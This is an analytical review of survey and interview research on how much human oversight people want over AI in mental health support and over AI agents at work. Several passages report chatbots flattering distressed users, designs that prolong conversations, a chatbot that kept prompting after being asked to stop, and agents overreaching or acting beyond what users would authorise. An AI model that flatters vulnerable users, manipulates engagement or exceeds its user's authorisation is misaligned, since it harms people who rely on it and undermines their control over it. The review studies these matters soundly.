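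Pew's 2022 survey found the same contrast nationally. In it, 65% of Americans would want AI used in their own skin cancer screening, where it flags suspicious patches of skin for testing, but only 20% would want a chatbot if they were seeking mental health support. People may object less to AI that looks for a problem than to AI that treats it. But they may also think software can judge a photograph of a mole better than a state of mind, so these results don't show how they would feel about AI that screens for depression.

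### Continuing therapy

People respond most negatively when polls present AI as a replacement for a therapist. When YouGov asked about this in 2026, 49% of Americans said they would be very uncomfortable. In the same surveys, 55% thought AI was worse than professionals at conducting therapy, so presumably many respondents saw it as an inferior substitute.

The share of adults under 30 who were comfortable with an AI therapist rose from 23% in August 2025 to 37% in spring 2026. YouGov gives a margin of error of four points for the whole sample, and the margin for a single age group is wider, but a 14-point rise is large enough to take seriously.

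People show much more support for AI in polls that offer it *with* a therapist. In May 2024, YouGov's *Can an AI chatbot be your therapist?* asked people who already knew about mental health chatbots how they would like to get them. Of this group, 48% wanted the chatbots integrated into existing services, 20% preferred standalone apps, and 16% would accept either.

An Australian survey from July 2025 shows most clearly the effect of adding "both" to the possible answers. In *Conversational AI or a human professional for mental health advice?*, Franze, Lushington and Loetscher (2026) recruited 500 adults online, 82 of whom had discussed their mental health with an AI and had also seen a professional. They asked these 82 what they would use for future support in an ideal world.

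| Answer | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 43 | 52% |
| A professional only | 22 | 27% |
| AI only | 16 | 20% |
| Neither | 1 | 1% |

In the survey, 65 people wanted a professional and 59 wanted AI, including 43 who wanted both. If the survey had made everyone choose one, those 43 could have produced a large majority for either side.

People who want both a chatbot and a professional don't necessarily want the professional to supervise the chatbot, since the professional may never hear about it. Franze and colleagues note that current systems offer no framework for supervising people's use of the two together.

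Lee and colleagues came closer to asking about human involvement in the AI's own work. They interviewed 29 patients of a Massachusetts health system between December 2022 and February 2023, and some of the researchers worked for Ieso Digital Health, a therapy company. The paper reports that "a majority of participants (n=11)" found AI with no human involvement unacceptable. The interviewers ran short of time and asked only 17 of the 29 about acceptability, so those 11 were 65% of the people asked and 38% of all participants. If they had asked the other twelve, the total could have been anywhere from 11 to 23.

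Most of the patients who were asked rejected AI therapy with no human involved. We can't infer from this what share of patients in general would reject it, particularly because the group was mostly young, white and female. Before answering, participants had also tried a prototype chatbot that gave only scripted replies, so some may have been judging a much cruder system than the ones people use now.

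Many of the patients Lee and colleagues studied wanted to use AI in addition to therapy with a person. The researchers summarise their finding as a preference for "humans in the loop", but nobody they quote asks for that in the strict sense, with a clinician approving each message.

A minority of the interviewees accepted AI with no human involved. One said it would be easier to write honestly with no person there to judge her. Another called it better than nothing, because it is so hard to find a nearby therapist who takes your insurance.

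That second answer raises the choice between AI and nothing, which none of the national polls offered. YouGov's respondents could imagine an in-person visit without considering who would pay for it or how long they would wait. Someone who can't get an appointment might answer differently even if she still wanted a human therapist.

### What people would give up for a human therapist

A discrete choice experiment gets closer to real decisions by making people trade one thing they want against another. Researchers describe a treatment by a few features, vary those features to create many versions, and repeatedly ask people which version they would take. The researchers can then work out how much a human therapist matters to people from what they give up to get one, without asking them directly.

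Jagemann, Stegemann and colleagues (2024), in *Gender differences in preferences for mental health apps in the general population*, ran an experiment like this with 2,108 German adults in August and September 2023. Each participant saw twenty sets of three treatments, and chose one treatment from each set or none of them. The treatments varied in four ways:

- **Provider:** a psychotherapist or an AI
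- **Cost to the patient:** nothing, €35 a month or €120 a month
- **Wait for feedback:** one hour or three days
- **Content:** emotions in social situations, behaviour in social situations, or relaxation techniques

A statistical model then gives each option a score, called a part-worth utility, which is higher the more people favour that option. Among women, for example, a psychotherapist scored 60.8 on average, an AI −60.8 and free treatment 99.6. Adding the scores for provider and cost shows how the average woman and man would rank some combinations of the two if the wait and the content were the same.

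| Treatment | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Psychotherapist, free | 160 | 158 |
| Psychotherapist, €35 a month | 68 | 59 |
| AI, free | 39 | 50 |
| Psychotherapist, €120 a month | −46 | −55 |

On these averages, people would rather pay €35 a month for a human therapist than use an AI for free, but at €120 they would choose the free AI. As a rough estimate, women would switch to the AI at about €57 and men at about €42, assuming the scores fall in a straight line between those two prices.

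Jagemann and colleagues also calculated how much each feature mattered overall. Cost accounted for 55% of the importance, the provider for 31%, content for 10% and waiting time for 4%. These percentages depend on the options the researchers offered, because a feature's importance comes from the gap between its best and worst options. The longest wait in this experiment was three days, whereas patients in Germany wait an average of 142 days between a first consultation and the start of therapy. The 4% is therefore very weak evidence of how people would choose if the wait were several months.

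Only about 8% of participants preferred AI to a human therapist. But the experiment had no option that combined the two, so it doesn't show how many would have liked an AI supervised by a therapist. An earlier choice experiment with 1,984 people, which Jagemann and colleagues cite, included treatment that blended digital and personal care, and it also found a strong preference for personal contact with a psychotherapist. Neither experiment had participants weigh human involvement against privacy, though the two often conflict.

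### Diagnosis

A clinician's involvement doesn't make most people comfortable with AI diagnosis. In Pew's 2022 survey, 60% of Americans said they would be uncomfortable if their own health care provider relied on AI to do things like diagnose disease and recommend treatments. Since a provider was already involved, these respondents apparently wanted the provider to make the judgments too. But the question covered all of medicine, and people may be more or less worried about psychiatric diagnosis.

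Interviews with patients had similar results. The people with obsessive-compulsive disorder generally accepted AI as a clinical tool if clinicians kept "interpretive authority", meaning that a clinician decides what the results show about the patient. One did not mind an AI helping to confirm the right treatment but would dislike it answering her directly in the therapist's place. A patient in Lee and colleagues' study worried that an AI would stereotype people and group them into diagnoses without a licensed professional involved. Others in that study were content for AI to support a diagnosis.

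Attitudes toward AI also depend on the illness. The patients and therapists in *Navigating the complexity of AI adoption in psychotherapy* were positive about AI for depression and anxiety but reluctant to consider it for more complex conditions such as psychotic disorders.

A quarter of Americans nevertheless use chatbots to diagnose symptoms, according to Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026). This is consistent with the discomfort if people treat the chatbot's diagnosis as a first guess. They can ignore what a chatbot suggests at home, but a diagnosis in their medical record may determine which treatment they get. The evidence shows that people want a human involved in both diagnosis and therapy, but not that they want one more for diagnosis.

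### Decisions in a crisis

People agree most widely about emergencies. Almost all of Lee and colleagues' participants thought a human would have to step in if a patient mentioned self-harm, suicidal thoughts or harming others. But the study excluded anyone with a history of suicide attempts, so it left out some of the people with the most direct experience of a crisis. Purohit and Heuer's interviewees, who live with mental health conditions and use chatbots for support, also considered AI inadequate in a crisis.

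Some people value a human's presence as much as a human's judgement. *Adolescent and Young Adult Preferences for the Delivery of Caring Contacts* reports young people's views on using AI in a programme of supportive messages. One described reporting suicidal thoughts in a survey and getting an automatic reply with a number to call, which felt automated and not really helpful. Another said an AI posing as a person would make someone feel even more alone.

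One of the Australians who wanted both kinds of support would reverse the usual division, turning to AI in a crisis and working with a professional over the long term. This is presumably because AI is available in the middle of the night and the professional isn't.

The most quoted figure on crises comes from Iris Telehealth, which supplies mental health clinicians to American hospitals and clinics and so has a commercial interest in people wanting human involvement. The company surveyed 1,000 US consumers in August 2025. Its chief executive reports in *AI Mental Health Crisis Detection* that 73% want human providers to have the final say in an emergency that an AI has flagged, while 8% would leave it to the AI.

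The result is plausible because it agrees with what patients say in interviews, but the exact percentage deserves little weight. Iris didn't publish the full questionnaire or explain how it found its respondents, and its two accounts of another result don't match. On its website, Iris reports that 49% would use AI to monitor their mental health automatically "without any clinical intervention". Iris Telehealth's press release, *Nearly 50% Open to AI-Enabled Triage for Faster Mental Health Treatment* (2025), describes the same 49% as willing to let AI monitor their faces, voices and typing if it meant earlier detection of risk. It is unclear which proposal respondents accepted.

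In Iris's other results, 32% preferred to keep full control over seeking help, with the AI telling them about a worrying pattern and leaving the next step to them. Only 22% trusted an AI to connect them to a professional immediately without their explicit permission. Many people may therefore want a clinician to overrule the AI but not want either to overrule the patient, which could happen in the night-time conversation.

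Some people want a friend or relative involved before a clinician. When asked what should happen first if an AI detected a risk of self-harm, 28% of Iris's respondents chose a message to a family member or friend they had picked in advance, and 27% chose a phone call from a trained counsellor within half an hour.

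## Why do many people use AI for support with no clinician watching?

Most people say they want a clinician involved in AI mental health support, but many already use chatbots for it with no clinician watching. Some can't afford a therapist or can't get an appointment. Others could see one, or already do, but prefer to tell a chatbot certain things because they feel less judged. Some began by asking a chatbot for help with work and gradually started talking about their lives, without ever deciding to use it for support. People on a waiting list might welcome a supervising clinician, but those who chose a chatbot for privacy could stop using it if a clinician were watching.

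### How many people do it

The best figure for American adults is the 16% from KFF's nationally representative poll of 1,343 people in February and March 2026. HAP's *Chatbots and health advice*, a hospital association's summary of the poll, gives 28% for people under 30 and 8% for those over 50.

HealthDay's *One-Third Of Young Adults Have Used AI Chatbots For Mental Health Help* (2026) describes a survey of Americans aged 18 to 24. Harvard Gazette's *Mental health chatbots for kids?* (2026) cites another survey, of people aged 12 to 21, in which those who used chatbots for support often hadn't told their parents.

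The highest figures come from broader questions. COVER's *Two thirds of adults use AI to help with mental health* reports on a survey by the insurer AXA, and Scientific American mentions one by George Mason University. Someone who asks a chatbot how to wind down before bed might count as a user in both surveys, but might not tell KFF that she had sought mental health advice. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) describes a study of adults who already use generative AI, so the share among all adults would be lower.

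| Source | People surveyed | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| KFF | 1,343 US adults | Mental health information or advice, past year | 16% |
| Harvard Gazette | People aged 12–21 | Mental health advice | 19% |
| HealthDay | 1,500 Americans aged 18–24 | Mental health support | 34% ever, 27% in the past month |
| Gawel | Adults who use generative AI | Emotional support, coping advice or similar help | Nearly a third |
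| Scientific American | People across age groups | Managing stress, anxiety or mental health needs | 54% |
| COVER | 19,000 people aged 18–75 in 18 countries | Help with mental health, at least occasionally | 63% |

It is harder to say how many of these people also see a therapist. *Six in 10 people use AI for mental health advice* (Kitson, 2026) reports that in the Irish part of AXA's survey, 61% had used AI for mental health advice and 45% had visited a mental health professional, so anywhere from 6% to 45% could have done both. DistilINFO, a health technology site, cites a 2025 survey in which 87% of people who used AI for mental health support had experience of human therapy, but that figure may include people who had a few sessions years ago. The therapy platform It's Complicated (2025) surveyed 225 therapy clients and found that 52.4% had used AI for their mental health or well-being.

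HealthDay reports that young adults who had used a chatbot for support in the past month were 2.2 times as likely as those who had not to have significant symptoms of depression, but no more likely to have turned to a professional. They were also 50% more likely to have asked friends for advice and 63% more likely to have turned to family, so they were not avoiding people altogether. They may have been unable to get professional help or may not have wanted it.

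### Lack of access to a clinician

Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement-Optimized Care*, make the most detailed case that people turn to AI because they can't get other help. Over six months, they studied 18 US adults who used general chatbots for emotional support at least once a week. All 18 gave an initial interview, eight kept a diary for four weeks, seven joined focus groups, and eight gave a final interview.

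Several participants had lost therapy or couldn't pay for it. One man stopped therapy because of the cost. Another couldn't afford $200, or even the reduced rate at BetterHelp, an online therapy company. A third moved to the United States and lacked the resources to find a therapist there. Their difficulties are common. Vecchione and colleagues cite an average wait of 48 days for behavioural health services in the US, and Harvard Gazette reports an average of four months for young patients.

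One woman said she wished she had somebody to talk to instead of a bot, and wouldn't wish her position on anyone. Vecchione and colleagues argue that people like her have constrained choices, so their continued use of a chatbot doesn't show that they trust it or accept its risks. Participants worried about privacy and becoming dependent, but giving up the chatbot would have meant losing support they couldn't get elsewhere. This explains how someone can tell a pollster that she wants a human therapist and still use ChatGPT for support.

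Lack of access explains only part of the chatbot use in these interviews. For most participants, the chatbot filled gaps in existing support rather than replacing it. They turned to it, for example, when a therapist wasn't available or a worry seemed too small to bring to a friend. Cheaper therapy would leave many of those gaps open. Most participants had also started using the chatbot for tasks such as planning or schoolwork, not as a substitute therapist. Their conversations became more personal so gradually that one participant noticed the change only after getting upset by a chat.

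We can't tell from this study how much of this use would disappear if therapy were free and immediate. Vecchione and colleagues used flyers, TikTok and community networks to recruit only people who already used chatbots every week, and they had no comparison group of people who lacked a therapist and didn't turn to AI.

Cost seems to matter to people who use AI for health information, but less than speed. In KFF's national poll, 65% of these users said a major reason was to get quick information or support, according to HAP. Some 36% said they felt more comfortable looking things up privately. KFF found that 19% gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason, and 18% gave not having a regular provider. Uninsured adults were somewhat more likely than insured adults to use AI for health (40% versus 31%).

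These answers cover health in general. Cost could matter more for therapy, which people may need every week for months, than for a single question about a rash. Speed and access also overlap, since an appointment in seven weeks doesn't help someone in distress who wants help now. Sentio's *Original Research*, a study of people who use AI for mental health, quotes a participant who asked an AI for help while her father was having a stroke and she was so overwhelmed that she wanted to die. Even someone with a good therapist might have done the same at that moment.

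### Fear of judgement

Vereckey's *Clients prefer AI to human advisers when the details are embarrassing* describes three experiments by Eric So, Abigail Sussman and Fiona Yang that test a different explanation. Most people would pay more for a human than for an equally competent AI, but people preferred the AI when getting help meant revealing something embarrassing.

In one experiment, 965 participants imagined having a problem such as a large credit card debt, which came from unavoidable medical bills for some and frivolous spending for others. Most wanted to explain the problem to a human unless its cause was embarrassing. A second experiment, with 744 participants, varied how embarrassing the problem was and how competent the advisers were. Either a sufficiently embarrassing problem, such as exaggerating one's professional qualifications, or a sufficiently skilled AI could lead people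 to prefer the AI.

In the third experiment, participants described a real financial or technical problem that embarrassed them to a human or an AI adviser, and the researchers paid them more for revealing more. Participants justified their behaviour 33% of the time to a human and 15% of the time to an AI. Apparently they felt less need to defend themselves when no person was listening.

None of these scenarios involved therapy, so the results carry over only in part. Someone with a debt wants a solution, and once she has it, the adviser's opinion of her hardly matters. A therapy patient may have to face the same person every week, which could make the fear of judgement worse. But she may also come to trust that person, and a one-off experiment leaves no time for that. A therapist might find the justifications useful, because how a patient defends herself can be part of the problem.

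Other evidence suggests that the fear does extend to health. In a poll PBS describes, about two in ten people who used AI for health information said they had been too embarrassed to talk to a person. One participant in a study by Vecchione and colleagues felt no shame with a chatbot but felt judged by real people, even while knowing they weren't judging. Reassurance from a kind therapist may not be enough for someone who feels that way.

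Many young Europeans find psychologists harder to talk to than chatbots. The Week's *More teens trust AI than therapists for mental health* (2026) reports an Ipsos BVA survey of 3,800 people aged 11 to 25 in France, Germany, Sweden and Ireland. It found that 51% found it easy to discuss mental health with an AI chatbot, close to the 49% for health care professionals but well above the 37% for psychologists. Finding chatbots easier to talk to doesn't mean preferring them, though, and a conversation with a psychologist may be hard because it is helping.

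The Harvard Gazette describes a November 2025 survey of 572 American parents, in which 76% were uncomfortable with AI-powered treatment for their children. They put accurate diagnosis, empathy, privacy and a medical professional's recommendation above cost and waiting time. A teenager who confides in a chatbot because it's quick and private is therefore probably using something her parents wouldn't choose for her.

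### Control over the conversation

Chatbot users can decide when to talk, how much to say and when to change the subject. Some of Purohit and Heuer's interviewees used this control to disclose things gradually. A user can type half a confession, delete it and return to it two days later, whereas a therapy session lasts an hour and the therapist can see the client hesitate.

The interviewees also set their own limits on what they would use AI for, based on what they had learned in therapy. Purohit and Heuer see this as competent use and object to treating it as misuse. But the interviewees also often took responsibility for protecting their privacy and managing the risks. Purohit and Heuer ask whether users should have to do this when companies and regulators could.

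Users control the pace less than they seem to, because a chatbot's design affects how long they stay. Several participants in Vecchione and colleagues' study complained that chatbots kept asking new questions at the end of chats. When one participant told the chatbot to stop asking, it still replied, promising not to bother her. Sessions recorded in diaries lasted from fifteen minutes to four hours. One man who cut back described something like withdrawal.

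Chatbots also tend to agree with their users. Many participants had written instructions telling the chatbot not to flatter them, which gives them some control but takes effort to maintain. Vecchione and colleagues point out that this effort is hardest when people are distressed, which is when flattery is most dangerous. One participant said a chatbot's questions made her spiral, and that a later conversation with her human therapist resolved the problem. People who use a chatbot to avoid a therapist may therefore also avoid disagreement they need.

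### What clients keep from their therapists

Many people who have a therapist don't tell that therapist about their chatbot. For *The Third in the Room*, a November 2026 report, the platform It's Complicated surveyed 324 clients and therapy seekers and 300 therapists across Europe. Balick (2026) describes the findings inconsistently in *Clients are supplementing therapy with AI*. He writes in the headline that six in ten clients who use AI haven't told their therapist, but in the text he writes that only six in ten have. Either way, about four in ten or more hadn't told their therapist.

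The sample isn't representative of European clients. It's Complicated tried to reach people beyond its own community in 2026, but clients who answer a survey about AI in therapy are probably more interested in the subject than most, and may be more willing to bring it up with a therapist.

In the same survey, 72% of therapists had had at least one client talk about using AI for mental health. Health Populi's *Most psychologists say their patients use AI for mental health support* (2026) reports that three in four of 1,242 US psychologists said their patients had talked about using AI. But the European figure would include a therapist who had heard this from only one of forty clients, so it doesn't show what share of clients tell their therapists.

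Some clients probably keep their chatbot use from their therapists deliberately, while others may not think it's worth mentioning. In the European survey, 47% of AI users found it easier to open up to a chatbot than to a therapist, while 13% found it harder. Tom Insel, a former director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, says people often use chatbots to discuss things they fear others will judge them for (Chatterjee, 2026, *A new paper says mental health therapists should talk to patients*). Chatterjee gives suicidal thoughts as an example, so a therapist may not hear about what she most needs to know.

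The *JAMA Psychiatry* paper that Chatterjee reports on recommends that therapists routinely ask clients about their AI use, as they ask about sleep and drinking. Its lead author, Shaddy Saba, hopes clients will discuss their chatbot conversations in therapy in increasing detail. A therapist might learn, for example, that a client is complaining to a chatbot about her husband instead of talking to him.

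User control and professional oversight conflict most directly over whether a therapist should see her client's chatbot conversations. The chats would be useful to her because they contain things the client didn't tell her, but the client may have used a chatbot to avoid telling her. A client who expects her to read the chats may stop writing the useful parts, yet if she never sees them, nobody qualified can notice that the chatbot is reinforcing the client's worst ideas.

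Jolicoeur (2026) describes Suzi Sanford, who asked the chatbot Claude for an overview of her chats since her last therapy session to help her remember what to bring up. Her therapist could learn more this way, but Sanford still decided what to mention. This works well for clients who want to be open but forget things, though it doesn't help when a client is hiding a danger.

### When a chat suggests danger

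AI companies have added some oversight of their own for people who use chatbots for support without a clinician. ChatGPT's trusted contact feature, for example, suits people who would rather have a friend or relative alerted than a clinician. But with this feature, a stranger at the company may assess the user's situation after a chat about suicide, and some people chose a chatbot specifically to avoid being assessed.

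Vecchione and colleagues think companies focus too much on moments of crisis. They say safety measures respond most clearly once distress is acute, but dependence and one-sided reassurance build up over weeks of ordinary chats. A reviewer who sees only the flagged conversation would miss most of this. They argue that accountability should focus on the design and commercial incentives that keep people talking, rather than on single replies or the response to a crisis.

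Users can react badly when a company changes a chatbot they rely on. One man in the study had built a romantic companion with ChatGPT. He said OpenAI "lobotomized" her when it withdrew the model GPT-4o, and that she began telling him they couldn't talk about certain things. He tried to move the companion to another company's chatbot, but the result felt like a copy of a copy. This one case involved losing a companion, not a crisis alert, but it shows that a user who dislikes a company's restrictions may try to take his conversations elsewhere, perhaps to a service with weaker protections.

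Evidence that monitoring makes people disclose less is mostly anecdotal. NPR's *Therapists are using AI to take notes* (2026) reports that Molly Quinn's therapist suggested an AI note-taking tool. Quinn asked for time to research it, then realised halfway through the session that the therapist's iPad was recording her. She kept talking, but felt violated afterwards. Landymore's *Woman Alarmed When Her Trusted Therapist Starts Recording Her With AI* reports that the therapist offered to stop using the tool, but Quinn left her anyway. In the same article, another therapist, Marisa Cohen, says that clients who know something else is listening may subtly change what they disclose.

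Quinn's case is weak evidence about monitoring in general, because her therapist recorded her before she had agreed. She might have accepted the same tool a week later. Cohen gives a professional opinion, not a measurement. Eric So, who worked on the embarrassment experiments, also believes that AI loses its appeal if people worry that a human will eventually see what they wrote, but the experiments didn't test this.

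Monitoring may not silence many people. They already confide in chatbots, even though these conversations lack the legal confidentiality of therapy and courts can demand them. Vecchione and colleagues found that participants who knew more about how companies handle data weren't reliably more concerned or more careful. One reasoned that if companies were going to use her data, she might as well benefit. But knowing that a company stores your messages is different from expecting a person to read them tonight and call somebody. Monitoring would also depend on users' ignorance if they kept confiding only because they didn't realise anyone might look.

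A proper test would randomly assign users to an app where no human reviews messages or to one where staff may read worrying ones, tell users clearly which one they have, and compare what they disclose. It would also need to follow people who quit. Without that, we can't treat the lack of a measured effect as a sign that monitoring is harmless.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 people would tell an unmonitored app they felt suicidal, and nobody would contact them. With monitoring, 30 keep quiet and 70 tell the app, and staff get help to half of those 70. So 35 people get help they wouldn't have had, while 30 miss any benefit from the app's reply, such as being shown a crisis line. Monitoring would probably be worthwhile on these numbers. If 80 kept quiet, only 10 would get help, and it probably wouldn't be. The company couldn't tell from its records alone how many had kept quiet,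 because people who had stopped mentioning suicide would look the same as people who were no longer in danger.

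## How much control do workers want over AI coworkers, and how much do they use?

Workers may have to answer for what an AI coworker does unsupervised, whereas people who confide in a chatbot often like that nobody is watching. In surveys, workers welcome AI on many of their tasks, but most people want humans to keep at least half the say in decisions about staff. As software developers, the heaviest users of AI agents so far, gain experience, they increasingly let agents act without asking them first. They may have learned to trust the agents, or they may be tired of answering their questions.

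### The Human Agency Scale

The Human Agency Scale describes how much a person has to contribute when an AI agent helps with a task. Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) devised it in *Future of Work with AI Agents* to complement the levels of driving automation, which start from what the machine can do. The last column of this table shows how each level would apply to correcting mistakes in staff pay, an invented example.

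| Level | Meaning | Correcting staff pay |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | The agent does the whole task alone | It finds the mistakes and works out what the company owes |
| H2 | The agent works best with a little human input | It asks the payroll officer about one odd case |
| H3 | Person and agent do better together than either would alone | It does the sums, and she knows which teams changed shifts |
| H4 | The agent can't complete the task without human input | It gets stuck until she interprets an unclear pay rule |
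| H5 | The agent can't function without continuous human involvement | She has to guide it through every correction |

Shao and colleagues stress that a higher level isn't better. They suggest automating tasks at H1 and H2, and using AI that works with a person for tasks at H3 to H5.

H3, the "equal partnership" level, is defined by who contributes to the result, not by who has authority over it. Two people can contribute equally to a report that only one of them has the right to sign. The other levels don't specify who has authority either. A head of payroll could insist on signing off corrections that the agent makes alone, while a clerk who helps the agent all day might have no power to reject its work.

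### Tasks that workers would hand over

Between January and May 2025, Shao and colleagues surveyed 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations about 844 tasks that people can do on a computer. The tasks came from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, and workers rated only tasks they had done themselves. After describing their jobs in a short spoken interview, they rated how much they enjoyed each task, how worried they would be about their jobs if an AI could do it, and then how much they wanted an AI to do it for them. The researchers also asked 52 AI experts what agents could already do, and put all the answers in a database called WORKBank.

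Shao and colleagues count workers as positive about automating a task if their average rating is above the midpoint of a five-point scale. Workers were positive about 46.1% of the tasks. Only about 7% of tasks averaged 4 or more, and 6% averaged 2 or less. The most common reason for wanting automation was to free up time for more valuable work. Workers in arts, design and media were positive about only 17% of tasks. One art director wanted AI to make the work less tedious but wanted "no content creation".

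Payroll clerks gave one of the highest scores, 4.6 out of 5, to issuing and recording pay adjustments after earlier errors. The AI coworker that finds the missing night-shift supplements does almost exactly this job. Only ten payroll clerks took part, though, and a clerk who wants an AI to do this work may still want to approve the payments.

On the Human Agency Scale, H3 was the most common level in 47 of the 104 occupations (45.2%). Editors were the only group who mostly chose H5. The tasks that workers put at H5 generally depended heavily on communication with other people.

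Shao and colleagues compared the level of human involvement that workers most often chose for each task with the level that experts thought feasible. Workers chose more than the experts on 47.5% of tasks, the same on 26.9%, and less on about a quarter. Financial examiners mostly chose H4 where the experts mostly chose H1, while aerospace engineers mostly chose H3 where the experts mostly chose H5. If workers were only trying to protect their jobs, we would expect far fewer cases like the engineers'.

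Neither group is clearly more reliable when they disagree. The experts knew more about agents, but the workers knew details of their tasks that a one-line description leaves out. Some of the mismatches are probably noise. Tasks had at most about eight worker ratings on average, so one or two people could change a task's level. The experts also agreed with each other only moderately, scoring 0.51 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They were judging the agents of early 2025, so they might choose lower levels for many tasks today.

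Workers who did the same task often differed in how much they wanted it automated. After the researchers accounted for characteristics such as age, income and attitudes to AI, differences between tasks explained only about 5% of the remaining variation in these preferences. Part of the other 95% must be random variation in people's answers, but an employer who sets one level of AI independence for everyone in a job will probably still frustrate many of them.

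### Being needed and being in charge

WORKBank measures only indirectly whether workers want to stay in control, though people often cite it as evidence that they do. Shao and colleagues describe the levels that workers chose as "desired", but they asked how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively". A worker could answer "a lot" because she expects the agent to make mistakes, and be glad to hand over the task once it stops making them. If most workers who chose H3 did so for this reason, their answers are weak evidence of what workers will want from an agent that rarely makes mistakes.

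Workers who chose H3 or higher could select from seven reasons why the task needed collaboration. One reason was that the task involved high-stakes decisions "which I would like to control". Most of the others were about what the task required, such as physical action, specialist knowledge or tact.

The spoken interviews also suggest that workers worried more about AI's reliability than about who had authority. Asked how they imagined using AI in their daily work, 28% expressed fears or other negative feelings. Of these workers, 45% doubted that AI was accurate, capable or reliable, 23% feared for their jobs, and 16% said that AI lacked human qualities. The wish to keep making decisions came up only as part of that last concern. However, the question was about everyday use, so people had little reason to discuss who should be in charge.

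*Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (2026) asked 202 US workers and 197 AI developers what AI should be like when it helps with particular tasks. Both groups preferred AI that is open to challenge over AI that presents its answers as definitive. They disagreed more about its manner, since workers wanted it to be straightforward and developers wanted it to be polite. The main analysis used a language model to simulate answers for about 10,000 tasks, but the human answers alone gave a similar pattern. The preference for AI that can be challenged comes a little closer to a wish for control, but it is less than wanting the final say, because an AI could listen to an objection and go ahead anyway.

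### Dividing decisions between people and AI

*Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, asked how humans and AI should share managerial decisions, including hiring, promotions, pay rises and the allocation of work. KPMG sells consulting on AI, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. The whole study covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, according to Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025).

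| Most acceptable split | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Humans only | 14% |
| 75% human, 25% AI | 45% |
| 50% human, 50% AI | 29% |
| 25% human, 75% AI | 10% |
| AI only | 2% |

Of those surveyed, 59% wanted humans to do most or all of the deciding, and 12% wanted AI to do most or all of it. Few wanted to exclude AI completely. In the same study, 53% of employees said they trusted AI for work purposes. This suggests that many people who would rely on AI for tasks like summaries don't want it to make decisions about things like pay rises.

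It's hard to know what people meant by a decision that is 75% human. They could have meant that an AI sorts 200 job applications and a manager makes every final choice, or that a manager decides three promotions and the AI decides the fourth alone. An even split is vaguer still, because it doesn't specify whose decision stands when the human and the AI disagree.

These answers also concern AI as a boss more than AI as a colleague. An employee may want a human to decide her promotion because she has to live with the result. With an AI coworker, she often gives the instructions herself, and is more likely to worry about being blamed for its mistakes.

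A survey of 448 Microsoft developers by Choudhuri and colleagues suggests that people give an AI coworker less autonomy on work where they are responsible for the outcome. The developers accepted more autonomy on demanding tasks, and those with more experience of AI or more tolerance for risk also accepted more. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) summarises the survey.

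### AI as an assistant and as a manager

Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 US workers who already used AI systems in their jobs. The workers' needs depended on who made the decision and who was accountable for it.

Six were doctors whose AI suggested diagnoses or flagged possible problems on scans. The doctors kept the final say and wanted explanations that would help them check the AI's suggestions.

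Five worked in banking, where software approved or refused loans. They appeared to customers to be in charge and had to explain the software's decisions, so they needed reasons they could pass on and alternatives they could offer. Lee, Lee and Mutlu call this an "accountability-authority asymmetry", in which a worker remains accountable for a decision that the AI has partly or fully taken over.

The other five included a recruiting director and two crew members at a chain, where software scheduled their shifts. Their AI directed their work or made recommendations that everyone expected them to follow. The researchers count this as management even when the AI formally only recommends. A worker who has to justify every rejected recommendation has little control in practice, despite being free to reject them. These workers needed ways to inspect the system's patterns, contest them and discuss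 them with others.

These interviews can't show how much more control people want over an AI boss than over an AI assistant. Each role appeared in only one line of work, and doctors might have different needs from shift workers whatever the AI's role. The loan and scheduling systems were also unlike an AI coworker that someone can talk to and redirect. Still, the interviews explain why a worker might accept an AI colleague and object to an AI boss with the same abilities. In the American survey of seven relationships, people also generally wanted the human to have at least as much authority as the AI, even when the human was the subordinate.

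### Experiments on when an agent should ask

In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students use OpenClaw, a general-purpose AI agent, for five tasks: finding a payment deadline in a folder, emailing a professor, comparing internship offers, planning two days of work, and checking whether an assignment was ready to submit. After each task, the students rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted the agent and how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

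The email caused the most concern. Trust fell to an average of 3.10, and the wish for approval reached 4.65. The assignment check caused less concern, although the researchers had classed it as higher in stakes. They suggest that people care most about actions they can't undo and other people will see. This is plausible, but only one of the five tasks involved sending anything, so students may also have disliked an agent writing to a professor in their name.

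Students regretted some of the agent's actions even when they rated the result as successful. Pochampally and colleagues use "delegation regret" for this feeling that the agent did something the user wouldn't have authorised. The payroll officer could feel it if her AI coworker sent sixty correct payments without showing her first. The students' regret is better evidence of a wish for control than the WORKBank ratings, because they felt it even when the output was good. They might still have been thinking of what could have gone wrong.

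*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes two larger experiments that compared different times for an agent to check with its user. In the first, by Zhou and colleagues, 48 participants preferred an agent that checked with them during a task to one that asked for confirmation only at the end. This makes sense for the payroll officer, who would rather correct a misread pay rule before the agent applies it to sixty people.

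In the second study, by Yan, 113 participants supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Yan compared having participants approve each action, having an AI model review actions automatically, and having participants write their own rules about consequences. The rules seem to give people the most say, yet they blocked less overreach by the agent than either alternative. People had also explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions that occurred. Leaving the most decisions to users therefore isn't necessarily the best way to prevent what they don't want.

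All three experiments paired one person with an agent, so they did not test teams, where one person may approve an action that affects a colleague's work.

### What users of coding agents do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how people supervise agents in real work. Anthropic analysed millions of interactions with agents built on its models, including Claude Code, its own agent that writes and runs software. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can turn on automatic approval and can interrupt at any time.

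| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

A turn lasts from the user's instruction until the agent stops working. The median turn is about 45 seconds, but the very longest grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

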